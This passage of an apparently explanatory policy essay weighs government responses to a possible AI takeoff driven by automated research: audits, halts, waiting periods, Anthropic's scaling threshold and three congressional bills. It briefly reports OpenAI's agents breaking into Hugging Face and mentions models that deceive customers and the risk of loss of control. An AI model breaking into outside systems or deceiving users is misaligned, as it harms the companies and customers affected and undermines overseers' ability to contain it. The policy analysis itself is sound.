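| Net value if a takeoff is 40% likely | +7.5 | +60 |
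| Probability needed to break even | 2.5% | 25% |

Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% will disagree about the halt, but both should want the audits.

Much of the case for audits comes from benefits that don't depend on a takeoff. An auditor looking for signs of runaway research may also find a security hole or a model that deceives customers. Without those benefits, the probability of a takeoff would have to be 10% for the audits to break even.

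The case for the halt depends heavily on how well it works. If it prevented 20% of the harm instead of 40%, the break-even probability would be 50%, and neither person would want it. A halt in one country could easily be that ineffective if companies elsewhere carried on. The halt would also be harder to reverse than a reporting rule, which a government can repeal, because a country that loses its lead in AI may never get it back.

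### Why not wait for clearer evidence?

A government could also prepare the means to halt development and use them only if warning signs appeared. Suppose the preparation costs 2, and the signs would appear in 80% of cases where a takeoff was coming and 10% of cases where none was. For someone who initially puts the probability of a takeoff at 5%, the signs would raise it to 30%, just enough to justify the halt. The plan is then worth +0.5, compared with −80 for halting immediately. For someone who starts at 40%, the plan is worth +88, compared with +60 for halting immediately, because it avoids most of the unnecessary halts.

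This works only if the warning comes early enough. If a late start made the halt half as effective, the plan would be worth only +24 to the person at 40%, who should then prefer to halt immediately. The person at 5% shouldn't halt even after seeing the signs.

Clear evidence might well come too late. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. In the model by Li and colleagues, an ideal observer could become sure of an acceleration less than two months before runaway growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates how slowly political institutions move in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing them to Treebeard, the sentient tree who takes a day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*.

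A government therefore has to prepare before it knows whether the preparation will be necessary. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask the government to slow anything yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that people must build these tools "before we need them".

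### Can a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

The formula's weakness is that a large enough H can make almost any p sufficient. If H were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the halt would be worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 4,000. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. A rule that leads to this conclusion must be flawed, though philosophers disagree about what the flaw is.

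The most defensible estimates of a fast takeoff by 2036 lie between about 10% and 40%, so the case for preparation doesn't depend on a tiny probability. It also holds even if we count only people alive today. Suppose a takeoff is 10% likely and has a 1% chance of killing everyone if it happens. That is a 0.1% risk to about 8 billion people, or 8 million deaths on average. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average, and governments spend a lot of money to save far fewer.

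However, the 1% is much harder to support than the 10%. The evidence about research productivity doesn't show how likely a takeoff is to kill everyone, and someone who puts that chance at one in a million will reach a very different answer.

Anyone who counts small chances of disaster also has to count those created by the measures meant to prevent it. A halt might let an authoritarian state develop the most powerful AI first, and a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt might abuse its power. These risks are a strong argument against drastic measures but hardly apply to audits.

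### Does the alarm serve the companies?

Sceptics have good reason to be suspicious of AI companies' warnings. METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may pay more for a company whose product helps build its own successor. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's finding alongside Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion and the evidence the company redacted.

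Salvaggio also objects that higher scores on computer-graded problems may not show progress in the other skills that self-improvement requires. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from their own unpublished papers and graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they didn't learn from feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

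Others doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the proposal wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics of the employees' statement accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

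In October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This complaint fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic spreads alarm to get strict rules that would burden its rivals. It fits better with the theory that Anthropic gains from seeming powerful and wants to keep its freedom.

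The companies' conflict of interest does not show that the warnings are false. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work at universities and research institutes, signed the same call for urgent preparation as the company scientists. But the conflict is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules or to rely on their figures. Someone who suspects hype has even more reason to want mandatory independent audits, which could expose it.

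### Would it distract from present harms?

One objection to acting now is that legislators have limited time, and a hearing on superintelligence takes a day they could spend on chatbots that harm children or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. The objection is weaker for measures that would help with both kinds of problem, such as independent audits and incident reports. Groups that campaign for consumers and children have asked for these alongside groups that worry about human extinction. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they both harmed a company and showed how hard such agents are to contain.

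The objection is stronger against measures that would help only in a takeoff, such as a treaty on automated research. These measures do compete with present problems for officials' time, so their supporters need to show that the risk is large enough to justify the effort.

### What if the rules come too early?

A bad rule can be worse than no rule. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a poorly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except a favoured one. Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees who signed the July statement, wrote that slowing AI would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

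Delay can also lead to deaths. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower progress, but it also mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure.

A rough calculation shows how large a reduction in risk would justify a delay. If a new cancer treatment would save a million lives a year, a four-month delay would lead to about 330,000 more deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 25,000, which is about 4% of the 0.1% risk in the earlier example. Four extra months could plausibly achieve this if researchers used them to fix known safety problems, but not if the companies just waited.

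The best way to limit the harm from premature rules is to make them narrow and easy to undo. A law can apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems, and it can expire unless legislators renew it. Starting by collecting information is also safer than starting by giving an agency broad powers to stop research.

### Watch, pace and prepare

Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments, which should make their preparations in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

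The most urgent step is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, because they use their newest models internally first and much of a takeoff could happen before the public saw any of them. Existing reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard figures for how much research AI does, how fast methods are improving, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI systems that do research more freedom.

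They also suggest putting independent evaluators inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. These measures would reveal danger and also provide the data needed to estimate the returns to research and the effect of scarce compute. If the data showed that a fast takeoff was unlikely, governments could drop the more expensive plans.

The next priority is the ability to control the pace of AI development. A government could allow development to continue only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to test some systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments would need ways to check that nobody was cheating on an international agreement. They could also share incident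 reports and rehearse a crisis in war games.

The remaining measures would help society cope if an explosion happened anyway. They include emergency plans for mass job losses or loss of control, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards to keep governments' use of AI lawful. Much of this would be useful even without a takeoff, particularly the medical defences, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

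The proposals do not specify what evidence should trigger each measure. Without agreement on that in advance, a government could spend the most important months arguing about whether to act yet.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has set a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 treats the threshold as met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

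Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought, in its review the same week, that the July models had plausibly crossed it already. This is compatible with the low catastrophic risk METR found, because the threshold is an early warning, meant to come before the danger. Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's main assessment and the policy.

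She may be right, but METR's finding of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help much. If AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. That is enough only if AI has to account for most of the doubling rather than all of it.

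The main published measurement ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't tell from it whether the true figure is above 2. A threshold would be more useful if it came with a named outside judge and a measurement specified in advance. Evidence that it had plausibly been crossed could be enough to trigger modest responses, such as extra audits, with stronger evidence required for a disruptive halt.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

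OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes to its pace were a good first step, but that he wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify. He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

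Anthropic made the clearest commitments on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models.

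*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen. The waiting period would set a minimum generation time, to use Ord's term. With a 60-day wait, a company could use at most about six successive generations a year, each to help make the next, however quickly it trained them.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its takeoff model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays:

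| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving methods for the next run.

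Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that these proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

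These figures are rough, because a few weeks earlier the acceleration at Anthropic had turned out much faster than this model predicted. They also measure only the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next AI model, the pause could be worth far more than two or three days. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what security and alignment work the company did.

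### Too little or too much?

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's commitment is hopelessly small. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Even if AI research stopped during each wait, six generations would add only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

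Lifland calls the steps helpful but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would also rather limit the compute companies use for AI research than block particular models. Such limits could slow the loop a great deal if AI labour can't easily replace experiments, but much less if it can.

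Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can develop it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half the lead. For people who think a takeoff unlikely, even that could be a lot to give up to postpone dangerous capabilities by a few days.

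The disagreement is partly about who should act first. A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of slowing but gains only part of the safety, because its rivals may carry on. So each company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing. A law requiring all of them to slow down would solve most of this problem within one country.

### Three bills before Congress

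By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill's original July version was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored that version, said regulation had to keep pace "without undermining American innovation".

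Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval requirement that covered only public release would do little about a takeoff, which could happen while the developer was still using the model internally. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a takeoff directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The bill is still a discussion draft, and only one of its backers is a Republican.

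Amodei supports embedded evaluators and wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. He opposes any law that would weaken companies' existing liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Even a successful bill would take time to have any effect. Bills that this Congress hasn't passed lapse when it ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, the measures would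 start more than ten years before full automation, and Congress would have time to correct any mistakes.
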